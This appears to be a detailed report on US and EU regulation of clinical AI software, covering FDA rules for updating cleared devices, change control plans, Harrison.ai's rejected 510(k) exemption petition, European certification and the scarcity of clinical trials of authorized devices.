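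The FDA and Medicare's innovation center also announced a voluntary pilot called TEMPO, meant to promote access to certain digital health devices while protecting patients, according to the FDA device center's annual report for 2025. Companies in the pilot can ask the FDA not to enforce some requirements, including premarket authorization, while they collect data from real use.

The rules are less settled for hospitals that build their own models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, neither treating them as commercial devices nor leaving them unregulated. Such rules could let a hospital use its own research model on its patients without waiting for a company to license, test and submit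 it. Patients elsewhere would still depend on someone submitting the model to the FDA.

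## How cleared devices are updated

After authorization, a company can keep improving its model in the laboratory. How far the version used in hospitals falls behind depends on how often the company releases a new one and whether the FDA has to review it again. For a 510(k) device, the company decides whether a change needs review, and FDA inspectors may later ask to see its reasons.

### When a change needs a new 510(k)

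Companies and the agency have sometimes disagreed about which changes could "significantly" affect safety or effectiveness, and therefore need a new 510(k). In its 2017 guidance on software changes, the FDA set out a series of questions for deciding:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity?
2. Does it only return the software to the specification that the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version does not adequately control, or call for new or different safeguards against such harm?
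4. Could it significantly affect how well the device performs its clinical task?

A change usually needs no new 510(k) if it only improves security, only corrects a departure from the specification, or neither affects serious risks nor could significantly alter performance. The company keeps a written record of its reasoning and releases the update. For any other change, it probably has to file a new 510(k) and wait for clearance.

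Suppose the maker of a collapsed-lung detector finds a security hole and a bug that cuts off long patient numbers. It can fix both and only has to document the changes. If it then retrains the model on 20,000 X-rays from portable machines to catch more collapsed lungs, it probably needs a new 510(k), because the FDA counts a significant improvement in performance as a significant effect, just like a deterioration.

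The company might instead retrain the model on recent X-rays to keep it current, expecting the same accuracy. It would probably still have to file, since the retrained model could miss collapsed lungs that the old one caught. If the company judges that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it has to file even when its tests go well. In its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA said it expected many changes to AI software to involve retraining or a new architecture, and that these would be subject to review.

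Companies still have some room for judgment. A company that adds a few hundred scans to a training set of 100,000 and gets the same results as before might conclude that the change could not have a significant effect. It would then release the new version without telling the FDA.

When making this decision, the company must compare the new version with the one the FDA last cleared, not the one it last released. If the cleared detector catches 90 percent of collapsed lungs and three small updates lower this to 89, 88 and then 87 percent, each drop looks trivial, but the company must judge the third update against the original 90 percent. The rule limits gradual loss of accuracy within one product, similar to the loss that can occur along a chain of predicates. However, whenever the FDA clears a new version, that version becomes the baseline for later updates.

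### How often companies update their devices

In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for updates in the FDA's public records. They started with the 521 authorizations on the agency's AI list in October 2022 and added 46 later ones, up to July 2023, that named one of the 521 as their predicate. They counted an authorization as an update if the device and its predicate came from the same company, had the same FDA product code and both used AI. This left 416 separate devices.

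Of these, 101 (24 percent) had at least one recorded update. Only six (1.4 percent) had an update that the company described as retraining on new data. The table shows what changed in the 101 devices, some of which appear in more than one row.

| What the company changed | Devices |
|---|---|
| Added a task, such as finding fractures in more parts of the body | 55 |
| Software, hardware or display, but not the model | 37 |
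| The model, in a way the company did not specify | 22 |
| The type of input, such as 3D as well as 2D mammograms | 21 |
| The design of the model | 13 |
| Retrained the model on new data | 6 |
| The intended patients, such as children as well as adults | 5 |

Even the six companies that reported retraining gave few details. One wrote that it had retrained its algorithm "on a larger database" but did not give the database's size. Three gave some idea of the amount of data: 400 scans for a prostate tool, twice as much data for a breast cancer tool, and 30 percent more for a heart ultrasound tool.

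Updates came a median of 17 months after the previous authorization, with a range from three and a half months to about six years. These figures cover only devices that had an update, and 315 of the 416 had none, some because they were too new. After adjusting for this, Wu and colleagues estimated that 20 percent of devices receive an update within two years, 30 percent within four and 35 percent within seven, which leaves about two thirds with no recorded update after seven years.

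Hospitals may receive more updates than this. The FDA's public records don't show changes that a company documented but didn't file, including any retraining it judged insignificant. The method would also miss an update if the company named a competitor's product as the predicate or the FDA gave the new version a different product code.

Some of the vaguer filings may also involve retraining, since a company that changed its model in an unspecified way, redesigned it or extended it to children may well have used new data. Counting all of these devices as retrained raises the total from six to at most 46, or 11 percent. Adding a task also involves training, but a fracture detector trained to read ankles is not necessarily better at reading wrists.

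The need to file can't be the only reason retraining is so rare. Adding a task generally requires a new 510(k) as well, yet companies added tasks to 55 devices and reported retraining for six. Wu and colleagues suggest that companies have a stronger commercial incentive to add features, which can attract customers, than to improve what a product already does. A company with few customers may not recover the cost of new data, expert labels and testing. Cheaper filing could still lead to more retraining, because an update that brings in little money is the first that companies drop when it also needs a regulatory application.

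### What happened when researchers retrained a model

Retraining can also make a model worse. Wu and colleagues showed this with models for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They used chest X-rays from three hospitals: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, Stanford Health Care in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Researchers trained a separate model on X-rays from each of three hospitals and tested it at the other two. All the models used DenseNet-121, a common type of neural network. The researchers then retrained each model on 5,000 X-rays from one of the other hospitals and tested it again, both there and at the hospital whose X-rays it was first trained on. None of the models was a marketed product.

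| First trained at | Retrained on X-rays from | AUC at the new hospital, before and after | AUC at the original hospital, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
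| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |

The NIH model performed poorly in Boston at first, with an AUC of 0.645. Retraining raised its AUC to 0.883, about the same as that of the model Wu and colleagues had trained in Boston from the start (0.879). A hospital that could use only the locked version would not have received this improvement.

At the NIH, however, the same retraining lowered the AUC from 0.835 to 0.691. A company that tested the new version only on X-rays from Boston would have seen a large improvement, and sending that version to every customer would have left patients at the NIH with a much worse detector than before.

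In the five cases other than Boston, the model lost more at its original hospital than it gained at the new one. On average, AUC rose by about 0.075 at the new hospital and fell by 0.176 at the old one. The Stanford model's AUC rose by only 0.012 at the NIH, which could be due to chance, and fell by 0.221 at Stanford.

Wu and colleagues' retraining method probably made these losses larger. They let all of a model's parameters change and used X-rays only from the new hospital, so nothing in the training discouraged the model from losing what it had learned at the original one. A company could mix in X-rays from the original hospital so that training also penalizes errors on them, freeze some of the network's layers so that their parameters stay the same, or stop training as soon as results at the original hospital begin to fall. Wu and colleagues mention the first two options but didn't test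 them, so their results show that retraining can do harm but don't show how much harm a careful company should expect.

Even retraining on the same data can produce a different model. Each score in the table comes from averaging the outputs of five models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The AUCs of the individual models differed by up to 0.056. A company therefore has to test the exact model it plans to release, at the cutoff it plans to use.

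A company could avoid the trade-off by giving each hospital its own version. The NIH would keep the original model and Boston would get the retrained one. Wu and colleagues recommend that regulators consider this. The company would have to test and maintain many versions, and a small hospital might not have enough cases of collapsed lung to test its version properly.

### Getting changes authorized in advance

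The FDA proposed the *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) in its 2019 paper and noted that it might need new legal powers to carry out the idea fully. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a company make a change without a new 510(k) if the change follows a plan the FDA has cleared. The same applies to plans approved with a PMA, and the FDA also accepts plans in De Novo requests.

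The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, published in final form in December 2024, explains what the agency wants to see in such a plan. The FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, and the 2025 version keeps the same three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. The maker of our collapsed-lung detector might write that it will retrain the model once a year on new X-rays to reduce false alarms. The maker would also say whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether staff will release each update or the software will update itself. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests that companies set clear limits on them.

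In the *modification protocol*, the company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The test images must be separate from the training images and should generally come from several other hospitals. The company compares the new version with both the originally authorized version and the latest one, using pass marks it set in advance. If the new version fails, the company must record the failure and may not release that version. It can repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan.

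The third part, the *impact assessment*, covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, including the risk that the device will work less well for some groups of patients. The company also has to explain how its tests address those risks.

A good plan would have caught the problem in the pneumothorax experiment if the test images had included some from the NIH. The retrained model would have failed the comparison with the original on those images, so the company could not have released it to every hospital. The company might still have been able to release it in Boston, because the FDA allows a plan to include different versions for different hospitals.

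### What a plan cannot cover

Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use and, for a 510(k) device, substantially equivalent to its predicate. In general they must also stay within its indications for use. The FDA gives the example of a tool that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The maker's plan covers retraining the model to catch more misplaced tubes and making it work with more X-ray machines, so the maker can do both without a new submission. Training the model to find collapsed lungs as well would probably require one, even if the new function were just as accurate.

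The company must also follow its own protocol exactly. In another of the FDA's examples, a company follows its plan to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results by a different standard from the one in its protocol. The plan no longer covers the change, so the company has to file.

A company can therefore use a plan to make an authorized product more accurate at its existing task, but can't do much to widen its range of tasks, the area where research models have their clearest lead. For example, it couldn't use a plan to turn a collapsed-lung detector into software that drafts whole reports. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, so it isn't general permission to adopt whatever model researchers publish next.

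Improvements under a plan also do not immediately raise the standard for competitors. A company that uses the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorized. The improved version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later 510(k).

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, unless it defined the change during the first one. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the law does not specify how much detail the company has to give about the change, and the EU's medical device rules have no direct equivalent of "substantial modification".

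### A plan in practice

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The disease can be hard to distinguish from more than 200 other lung diseases, and doctors may have to remove a piece of lung to be sure. In 2024, the FDA authorized the first version, which analyzes only CT scans, through the De Novo route, together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how IMVARIA used this plan to make version 2.

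The new version combines the old model with a second one that also takes into account the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air a person can breathe out. If any of this information is missing, the software uses the old model alone. Under the plan, version 2 had to pass two kinds of test:

- **Minimum accuracy.** Sensitivity had to be above 30 percent and specificity above 80 percent, the same thresholds as for version 1.
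- **No large loss.** Neither measure could be more than 10 percentage points lower than for version 1, after allowing for chance.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 found 34 of the 83 and version 2 found 37, so sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent. False alarms fell from 29 to 26, which raised specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 percent. The versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two.

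To test for a large loss, the researchers calculated a confidence interval for the change in each measure. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points, with an interval from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. Version 2 passed on sensitivity because a loss of 1.2 points is well within the permitted 10, and it passed on specificity by a wider margin.

A slightly worse model could also have passed the test. If sensitivity had fallen by 3 points, with an interval from a loss of 8 to a gain of 2, the result would still have been within the margin. Such a margin makes sense for a change that brings another benefit, such as fewer false alarms, but passing does not show that the model improved. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the gains here were small enough to be due to chance.

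Another weakness is that the company had already tested version 1 on the same 300 patients. None of them was in the training data, and using the same patients makes the comparison between versions more precise. But a company that tests one version after another on the same patients may choose one that happens to perform well on that group. Results from new hospitals would be more convincing, especially since company staff were among the researchers.

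Updating Fibresolve in this way spared the company another application, and a radiology 510(k) takes about five months to review. The company still had to develop and test the new model, as it would under any plan.

### How many devices have a plan

Few companies have obtained a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) so far, although the FDA favours this route over exempting radiology software from review. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them (5.4 percent) had a plan, the earliest dating from the third quarter of 2023.

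*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) reviewed records up to April 2026 and found 34 radiology AI devices with a plan, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. The FDA authorized 335 AI devices in 2025. If about three quarters of them were in radiology, as on the FDA's full list, roughly 9 percent of the radiology devices authorized that year had a plan.

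Almarie and colleagues found a much higher figure, with plans for 28 of the 168 devices they examined from 2024 (16.7 percent). Even by this count, the highest of the three, five out of six devices had no plan. The three counts are inconsistent, because the 28 plans from 2024 and the 22 radiology plans from 2025 add up to 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. Inconsistent records may be part of the reason, since the radiology review found that the FDA's database and the device's own summary disagreed for nine of its 34 devices.

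### Why so few companies use them

The plans are new, and companies may need time to learn how to write them. In 2025, an FDA official responsible for digital health policy said that PCCPs were still in their early stages, according to Citeline's *PCCPs, International Harmonization, Nutrition Labels And More AI Updates From FDLI*. This explanation fits the jump in radiology plans in 2025, the first full year after the final guidance, and the authorization of many of the 794 devices before that guidance existed.

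Writing a plan is also a lot of work at an inconvenient time. While a company is still trying to get the first version on the market, it has to decide how it will collect data and what counts as success, before it knows what its next model will look like. If the FDA finds problems with the plan that the company can't resolve, the agency may authorize the device once the company withdraws the plan. A company in a hurry might withdraw its plan, and would then be counted as not having one.

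The FDA does not let companies use a Special 510(k), a shorter application for changes to a company's own device, to add a first plan to a product already on sale. They have to file a fuller 510(k), which makes little sense for a single small update. Baumhardt (2025), a specialist in device regulation, calls the restriction unfortunate in the commentary *Small Change*. Inexperience seems to be less of an obstacle, because Dabek and colleagues found that companies with differing levels of experience had obtained plans.

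Perhaps the most important reason is that plans don't cover the changes companies make most often. In the study by Wu and colleagues, more than half of the updated devices had gained a new task, which would usually fall outside a plan. Retraining, the change plans suit best, was reported for only six. A company that doesn't expect to retrain its model has little reason to seek permission to do so, and companies can already make small enough changes without filing.

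If companies are still getting used to the plans, the share of new devices with one should keep rising, but if companies mainly want to add features, it will level off while most devices still have none. Dabek and colleagues did not determine which explanation is right and concluded that "unidentified barriers" remain.

### What hospitals can find out

Of the 43 plans that Dabek and colleagues found, 90 percent had a public list of the planned changes, 83 percent had a public protocol, 74 percent had a public explanation of how the company would notify users, and 72 percent had a public impact assessment. All four were public for 31 devices, or 72 percent of the plans. Elements that were not public may still be in the confidential file.

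The radiology review scored the public documents on eight points from the FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from zero to eight and averaged five. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or a threshold at which the company would retrain the model.

Monitoring matters because a locked model can still become less accurate, for instance when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies to identify any triggers for retraining, such as measured drift in the data. Some companies may have told the agency their triggers, but a hospital can't check this from the public summary. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI after it goes on sale, argues that current rules provide no systematic response when a model's performance drifts.

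It is also hard to tell whether a company has used its plan, because changes that follow the plan need no new filing and don't show up in the FDA's database as new clearances. A researcher who repeated the count by Wu and colleagues would miss them, and the records would become less complete as more companies adopted plans.

Hospitals therefore depend on the company to tell them about new versions. Among devices with a public notification plan, 70 percent relied at least partly on changes to the label or instructions, 33 percent on messages in the software, 30 percent on contacting users directly and 18 percent on release notes. Just over half used more than one method. If the maker of a collapsed-lung detector only revised the instructions, a radiologist who had read them once at installation might not realize that the model had changed.

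## The case for lighter premarket review: a US petition and European experience

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes radiology AI, asked the FDA to let experienced makers sell certain new products without a 510(k). Existing rules don't offer this, since a predetermined change control plan generally can't add a new task to a device. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026, and its final order, reported in September 2026, kept premarket review in place.

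### What Harrison.ai proposed

The FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists the four types of software that the petition covered:

- software that marks suspicious areas on an image
- software that helps diagnose a lesion that may be cancer, for instance by scoring it
- software that both detects and diagnoses
- software that moves urgent scans up the queue and notifies a doctor

A company could skip the 510(k) for a new product if it already had clearance for a related one. For triage software, the earlier clearance had to be for another triage product. For the other three types, clearance for any of the three was enough, so a company with a cleared tool for marking broken wrists could have started selling one that scores breast lesions.

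The company would still have had to meet the existing requirements for these device types, including testing requirements, but no FDA reviewer would have checked the results before sale. In exchange, it would have had to monitor the product's performance in use, let hospitals export the product's results, put the instructions inside the software, and sell only to sites that train their staff to use it. Companies could still have filed an ordinary 510(k) if they preferred.

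The product codes involved account for about 15 percent of the clearances on the FDA's AI list, according to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*. None of the four types is software that drafts reports, the task on which research models have their clearest lead. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced a Breakthrough designation for its own report-drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The FDA has not authorized the software, and the exemption would probably not have changed that.

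The government had already proposed lifting review for broad classes of AI and computer-aided detection software in January 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration. The next administration dropped the plan, as AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reported. This time, the law would have treated the petition as granted if the FDA had not answered within 180 days, and the agency answered after about 160.

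### The argument from delay, cost and access

Harrison.ai's best evidence is the difference between what it sells in America and elsewhere. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026), its reply to the refusal, the company says radiologists in Sydney, London and Hong Kong have tools that detect hundreds of findings on chest X-rays and other scans. Its nine US clearances cover 13 indications on chest X-rays and brain CTs. The broader product already exists, so a shortage of good models can't explain the difference.

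Other companies gave similar accounts. Quibim, a Spanish imaging company, said makers must seek narrow clearances for single findings, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. A brief from the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Docket FDA-2025-P-5560* (2026), names four companies, including Harrison.ai and Quibim, that submitted comparisons showing that their American products are much narrower than their European ones. All four would gain from lighter rules, though it is easy to check which findings their products are authorized to detect.

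The cost of the tests required for review can lead a company to include fewer findings in a product. For many of these devices, the FDA expects a reader study, in which a group of radiologists reads the same scans with and without the software. If 15 radiologists each read 300 X-rays twice, the study requires 9,000 readings, and separate studies for 100 findings would require 900,000. A company could test many findings on the same X-rays, as Harrison.ai wants to do, but a condition that appears on one X-ray in 500 would probably be absent from a set of 300 unselected X-rays. The company would have to seek out cases of the rare condition or leave that finding out of the product.

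Statistics on review times don't capture this loss. If a company drops 90 findings and gets the other ten cleared in five months, the record shows a five-month review. Harrison.ai says the FDA does not systematically track how often companies shrink a product in response to the agency's feedback, so nobody knows how common this is.

The company's claim about access is weaker. The company says that AI assists with only about 1 percent of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States and attributes this to regulation. But American hospitals also make little use of products that the FDA has already authorized, partly because insurers rarely pay for them. A broader product might sell better, since one purchase would replace several, but it would face the same payment problem.

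### What radiologists and patient groups wanted

The FDA received more than 45 comments on the petition, and most opposed it, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Innolitics analyzed 20 of them and counted six in favour, eight in favour with conditions and six against. It misread the letter from the American College of Radiology (2026) as opposing the petition. The College takes no position on whether the FDA should grant the petition, and makes ten recommendations in case it does.

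Many of the members the college had consulted doubted that one clearance was a good guide to a company's next product, especially for another part of the body or another type of scan. The college also worried that a company might get an easy product cleared just to gain the exemption for harder ones. It therefore wanted the earlier clearance to be for the same type of device, on a similar kind of scan, with technology of similar risk. Under its version, a company with a cleared chest CT tool could have added an abdominal CT tool without review, but a company with a cleared chest X-ray tool could not have added a chest CT tool that way.

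Another objection was that exempt devices would have no 510(k) summary. These summaries are thin, but the college calls them the main public source on how a device performs, and it asked for a public fact sheet on each product in their place. It also wanted every hospital using an exempt device to send data to a national registry that compares performance across sites. The college runs such a registry, so it has an interest in this proposal, but hospitals would have needed some independent check. Small practices can't easily test software themselves, and nobody pays them to do it.

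The college came closer to the petitioner's position on one point. It suggested that the FDA could consider accepting tests of the software alone, instead of reader studies, for devices that only doctors qualified to read the images may use. This would remove much of the cost that Harrison.ai complains about, without requiring an exemption.

RSNA (2026), which represents radiologists and other imaging professionals, opposed the petition outright. It stressed that the exemption would cover new products as well as updates, and that radiology AI can fail silently because a missed finding looks just like a normal scan. It accepted that locked models can become less accurate over time. To address this, it proposed making change control plans mandatory and letting radiologists, as well as companies, report poor performance directly to the FDA.

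Patient-safety groups were blunter. The Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging called the proposal "a dangerous gamble with patient lives", according to Radiology Business. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) cited older detection software for mammograms. Clinics adopted it widely before anyone had shown that it helped patients, and later studies found more false positives and no clear reduction in deaths. This is a good reason to distrust accuracy figures produced before a device is sold, but a weaker argument for premarket review, because the FDA had reviewed and approved that software.

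Companies were also divided over the petition. Lunit, a Korean maker of cancer detection software, supported it and said that repeating the 510(k) for each small update or new type of lesion adds little safety. RevealDx, which had just obtained a clearance, asked the FDA to reject the entire petition. Commercial interest could explain both positions. The exemption would have favoured companies that already had a clearance, especially those with many products waiting, over newcomers.

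The comments showed less agreement than Harrison.ai later claimed. The company wrote that commenters broadly agreed that the gap between America and other countries is real and that it hurts patients. But the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include more than 200 health systems, told the FDA that the current framework "is working" and filters out weak algorithms.

### Why the FDA refused

The FDA rejected the petition point by point in a 16-page letter. The refusal surprised some observers. According to *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026), the Trump administration had told agencies to remove barriers for AI companies, and the new head of the FDA's digital health center had once worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary.

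**An earlier clearance is weak evidence of a company's competence.** Clearance applies to one device and doesn't certify that the company knows how to build and test the next one. The agency added that a company with a clearance may not have experience of the processes used to develop the cleared device. It may, for instance, have bought the device from someone else.

**The types of software are not interchangeable.** Software that marks findings has to be tested on whether it finds them, while software that only scores a finding the doctor has picked out has to be tested on whether the score is right. Even within one type, a new disease calls for different scans, different expertise and a different way of establishing who has it. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reported that Harrison.ai had grouped three of the types together because their legal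 requirements are largely the same. But two products can face the same written requirement, such as proof that radiologists do better with the software, and still need quite different studies to meet it.

**Radiologists can't always see an error.** One of the FDA's criteria for an exemption is that users can readily detect harmful changes in a device, or that such changes would not materially increase risk. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists can check the software's output against the image. The FDA replied that the truth is often unknown when they check. If software marks a spot on a mammogram, the doctor may need a biopsy to learn whether the mark was right.

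This reply is convincing for cancer but less so for some other conditions. When the tool flags a collapsed lung, a radiologist can usually confirm it by looking at the image again. Misses are harder to notice, and a gradual decline in sensitivity is harder still. If a hospital sees 20 collapsed lungs a year and the tool's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent, the tool would miss about four cases instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance.

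**Adverse event reports can miss software errors.** The petition emphasized the small number of adverse events linked to these devices. The FDA answered that companies and hospitals don't record failures such as false positives as adverse events, and that its own review may be one reason the number is low. The American College of Radiology similarly said that a radiologist who disagrees with the software writes the correct finding in the report and moves on. Harrison.ai now says that it has processed more than 16 million studies with no serious incidents reported, but for the same reason, we can learn little from that record about how often its software is wrong.

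**The petition left each maker to decide how much monitoring its product needed.** Carey reports that it gave the FDA no way to evaluate the individual plans. STAT's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) cites a 2024 report in which Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, noted that the FDA itself had recognized its surveillance as "inadequate". An exemption would have moved the main safety check from before sale, when the FDA has staff and legal power, to after sale, when it has little of either.

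The agency also held that the law did not allow the exemption, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*. It pointed companies to change control plans and to its pre-filing advice. These only partly address the complaint, because a plan would let Harrison.ai improve the 13 indications it has but not add the others.

### Delay or useful screening

As evidence, the FDA cited a look back at its own files on every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put every one on hold before clearing it, in each case partly because of problems with the company's performance testing or its results. Many of these companies already had a clearance for similar software.

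The FDA took this as proof that experience with one product doesn't carry over to the next. Harrison.ai concluded instead that if every company fails, including the experienced ones, the standard itself may be the problem.

The figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because about four in five radiology 510(k)s go on hold for at least a week. Neither Carey nor Harrison.ai says how many devices were cleared under the code. If four in five are held, the chance of every device being held would be about 33 percent with five devices and about 1 percent with 20. The reason for the holds is more informative, since every file had a problem with performance testing and not just, say, a missing form.

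All of these devices were eventually cleared, so the holds delayed them but didn't block them. Some holds may have led to improvements and others may not have. For example, a reviewer might ask the maker of a collapsed-lung detector to break its results down by type of X-ray machine. If the company already has the data, reruns the analysis and gets the same software cleared, patients have waited only for a better description of its performance. If the new analysis instead shows twice as many false alarms on portable machines, the company might change the cutoff or exclude those machines from the label. Both cases would count as holds over performance testing, so that category doesn't show whether a hold improved anything.

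Radiology companies spend an average of 72 days answering the FDA, or about 90 excluding files that were never held for long. That is little time to recruit radiologists and run a new reader study, so many holds probably end with further analysis or a narrower claim. Harrison.ai's complaint that reviewers pressure makers to remove findings is consistent with this, but review is partly meant to remove findings that a company can't show its product detects.

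The FDA has the better argument on the petition itself. Harrison.ai was asking it to trust that a company with one cleared product would test its next one properly, but in the only group of files anyone has described, no company's testing satisfied the reviewers at the first attempt. Some of their objections may have been petty, but probably not all. The holds don't show how much safer or more accurate the devices became, though, and some of the delay may well be avoidable. The FDA could settle this by publishing what the company changed in each held file before clearance. Harrison.ai has since proposed a formal way to challenge a study requirement before paying for the study, which would reduce needless delay without removing the check.

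### How Europe authorizes the same software

In the European Union, a company puts a CE mark on its device to declare that the device meets EU law. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a *notified body* must first certify the product. Notified bodies are designated by a national authority and paid by the company, and most are private organizations, such as Germany's TÜV SÜD. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, most software that informs diagnosis needs such a certificate. Under the older rules, companies could declare much of this software compliant themselves, and some of those products may stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their makers don't change them significantly.

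The notified body audits the company's quality system. For the middle risk classes, which include most radiology AI, it examines the technical files of only a sample of products. The company must evaluate the clinical evidence for each product but doesn't have to show equivalence to a predicate. Europe already does something close to what Harrison.ai wanted, with more scrutiny of the company and less of each product, except that an outside body inspects the company every year.

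In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, companies reported that certification by this route took 13 to 18 months on average, compared with about five months for a radiology 510(k) in the United States. The European figure covers all kinds of devices, at a time when notified bodies had a backlog, and it includes the audit of the company. Even so, slow American review is unlikely to explain why products in Europe are broader. The kind of evidence each system requires is a better explanation, since a European certificate can cover many findings without a reader study.

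The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for medical AI that a notified body must review, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2027, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to August 2, 2028. For now, only the medical device rules apply.

### Earlier access and later testing

Newer and broader detection software seems to reach Europe first. European hospitals were using DeepHealth's foundation model before the FDA cleared Chest XRay, and six of the seven products in the Sheffield lung cancer test had a CE mark but no FDA clearance. Regulation does not explain all of this lead, because many of these companies are based outside the United States and may start with the markets they know.

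European products are not clearly better tested. In two censuses of CE-marked radiology AI, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) and Antonissen and colleagues (2025) searched for peer-reviewed studies of each product. They found studies for 36 percent of 100 products in 2020 and 66 percent of 173 in 2023. The share with evidence of anything beyond accuracy, such as an effect on doctors' decisions, patients or costs, rose from 18 to 31 percent.

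Lin and colleagues found a publication for only about a third of the devices authorized in the US after 2021, but that figure is not directly comparable with the European ones because their census covered all specialties and counted each clearance separately. Many products are also sold in both markets, so a study of such a product counts for both. The clearer difference is that the EU requires no public summary for most AI software.

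Much of the best independent testing has also come from Europe, including the Sheffield study and the English comparison of eye-screening software. Researchers there could test a wide range of products partly because so many were already on sale. That also meant hospitals could already buy the least sensitive product in the Sheffield study when researchers found that it missed most of the visible cancers. The published results don't name the products, so we can't tell whether FDA review would have stopped that one.

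## Clinical trials of authorized systems

Even an accurate tool helps a patient only if a doctor sees its output and acts on it, and the action does some good. Suppose a hospital's collapsed-lung detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent, so it flags 90 of every 100 cases. Radiologists would have spotted 85 of those just as quickly without it, so only five patients could benefit. If nobody sees two of those five flags until morning and a radiologist wrongly dismisses a third, two patients get earlier treatment. If one of them had a small collapse that would have healed anyway, the detector has helped one patient in 100.

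Software can also make doctors less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Twelve of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, far more than a real product would produce, so the experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists but not how often this happens in practice.

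Doctors can also gain little from good advice. In another experiment in the same review, the general-purpose model GPT-4 scored 92 percent on written cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who couldn't.

Measuring all of this together requires a clinical trial, ideally one that randomly assigns patients, clinics or days to care with or without the software.

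### Counting the trials

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of the 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's list in December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5 percent) to a registered trial. Twelve had results in the trial registry, and 12 had a journal article. Only three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured accuracy. Radiology, which accounts for most of the devices, had three registered trials.

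These numbers depend on how the researchers searched. They used software to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, so they would miss any trial whose number the company didn't list there. A company writes its summary before clearance, so the summary won't include a trial that a university starts two years later. The researchers also searched medical journals for device names combined with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission", but this would miss trials that measured other outcomes.

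Two large trials that the census should have found suggest that it undercounted. The Swedish MASAI trial tested Transpara, the FDA-cleared mammography product, on more than 100,000 women. The British trial *PROTEUS* (2024) tested EchoGo Pro, the heart ultrasound software whose predicate was a breast ultrasound tool. Both are on ClinicalTrials.gov, the registry the census used, and each took place in a single country outside the United States. None of the census's 34 trials is listed as taking place in a single country outside the United States, although one has no location given. The census therefore almost certainly missed at least one of the two trials, and probably both.

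Windecker and colleagues counted 53 devices with a prospective study, which is consistent with this, though some of those studies may never have been registered.

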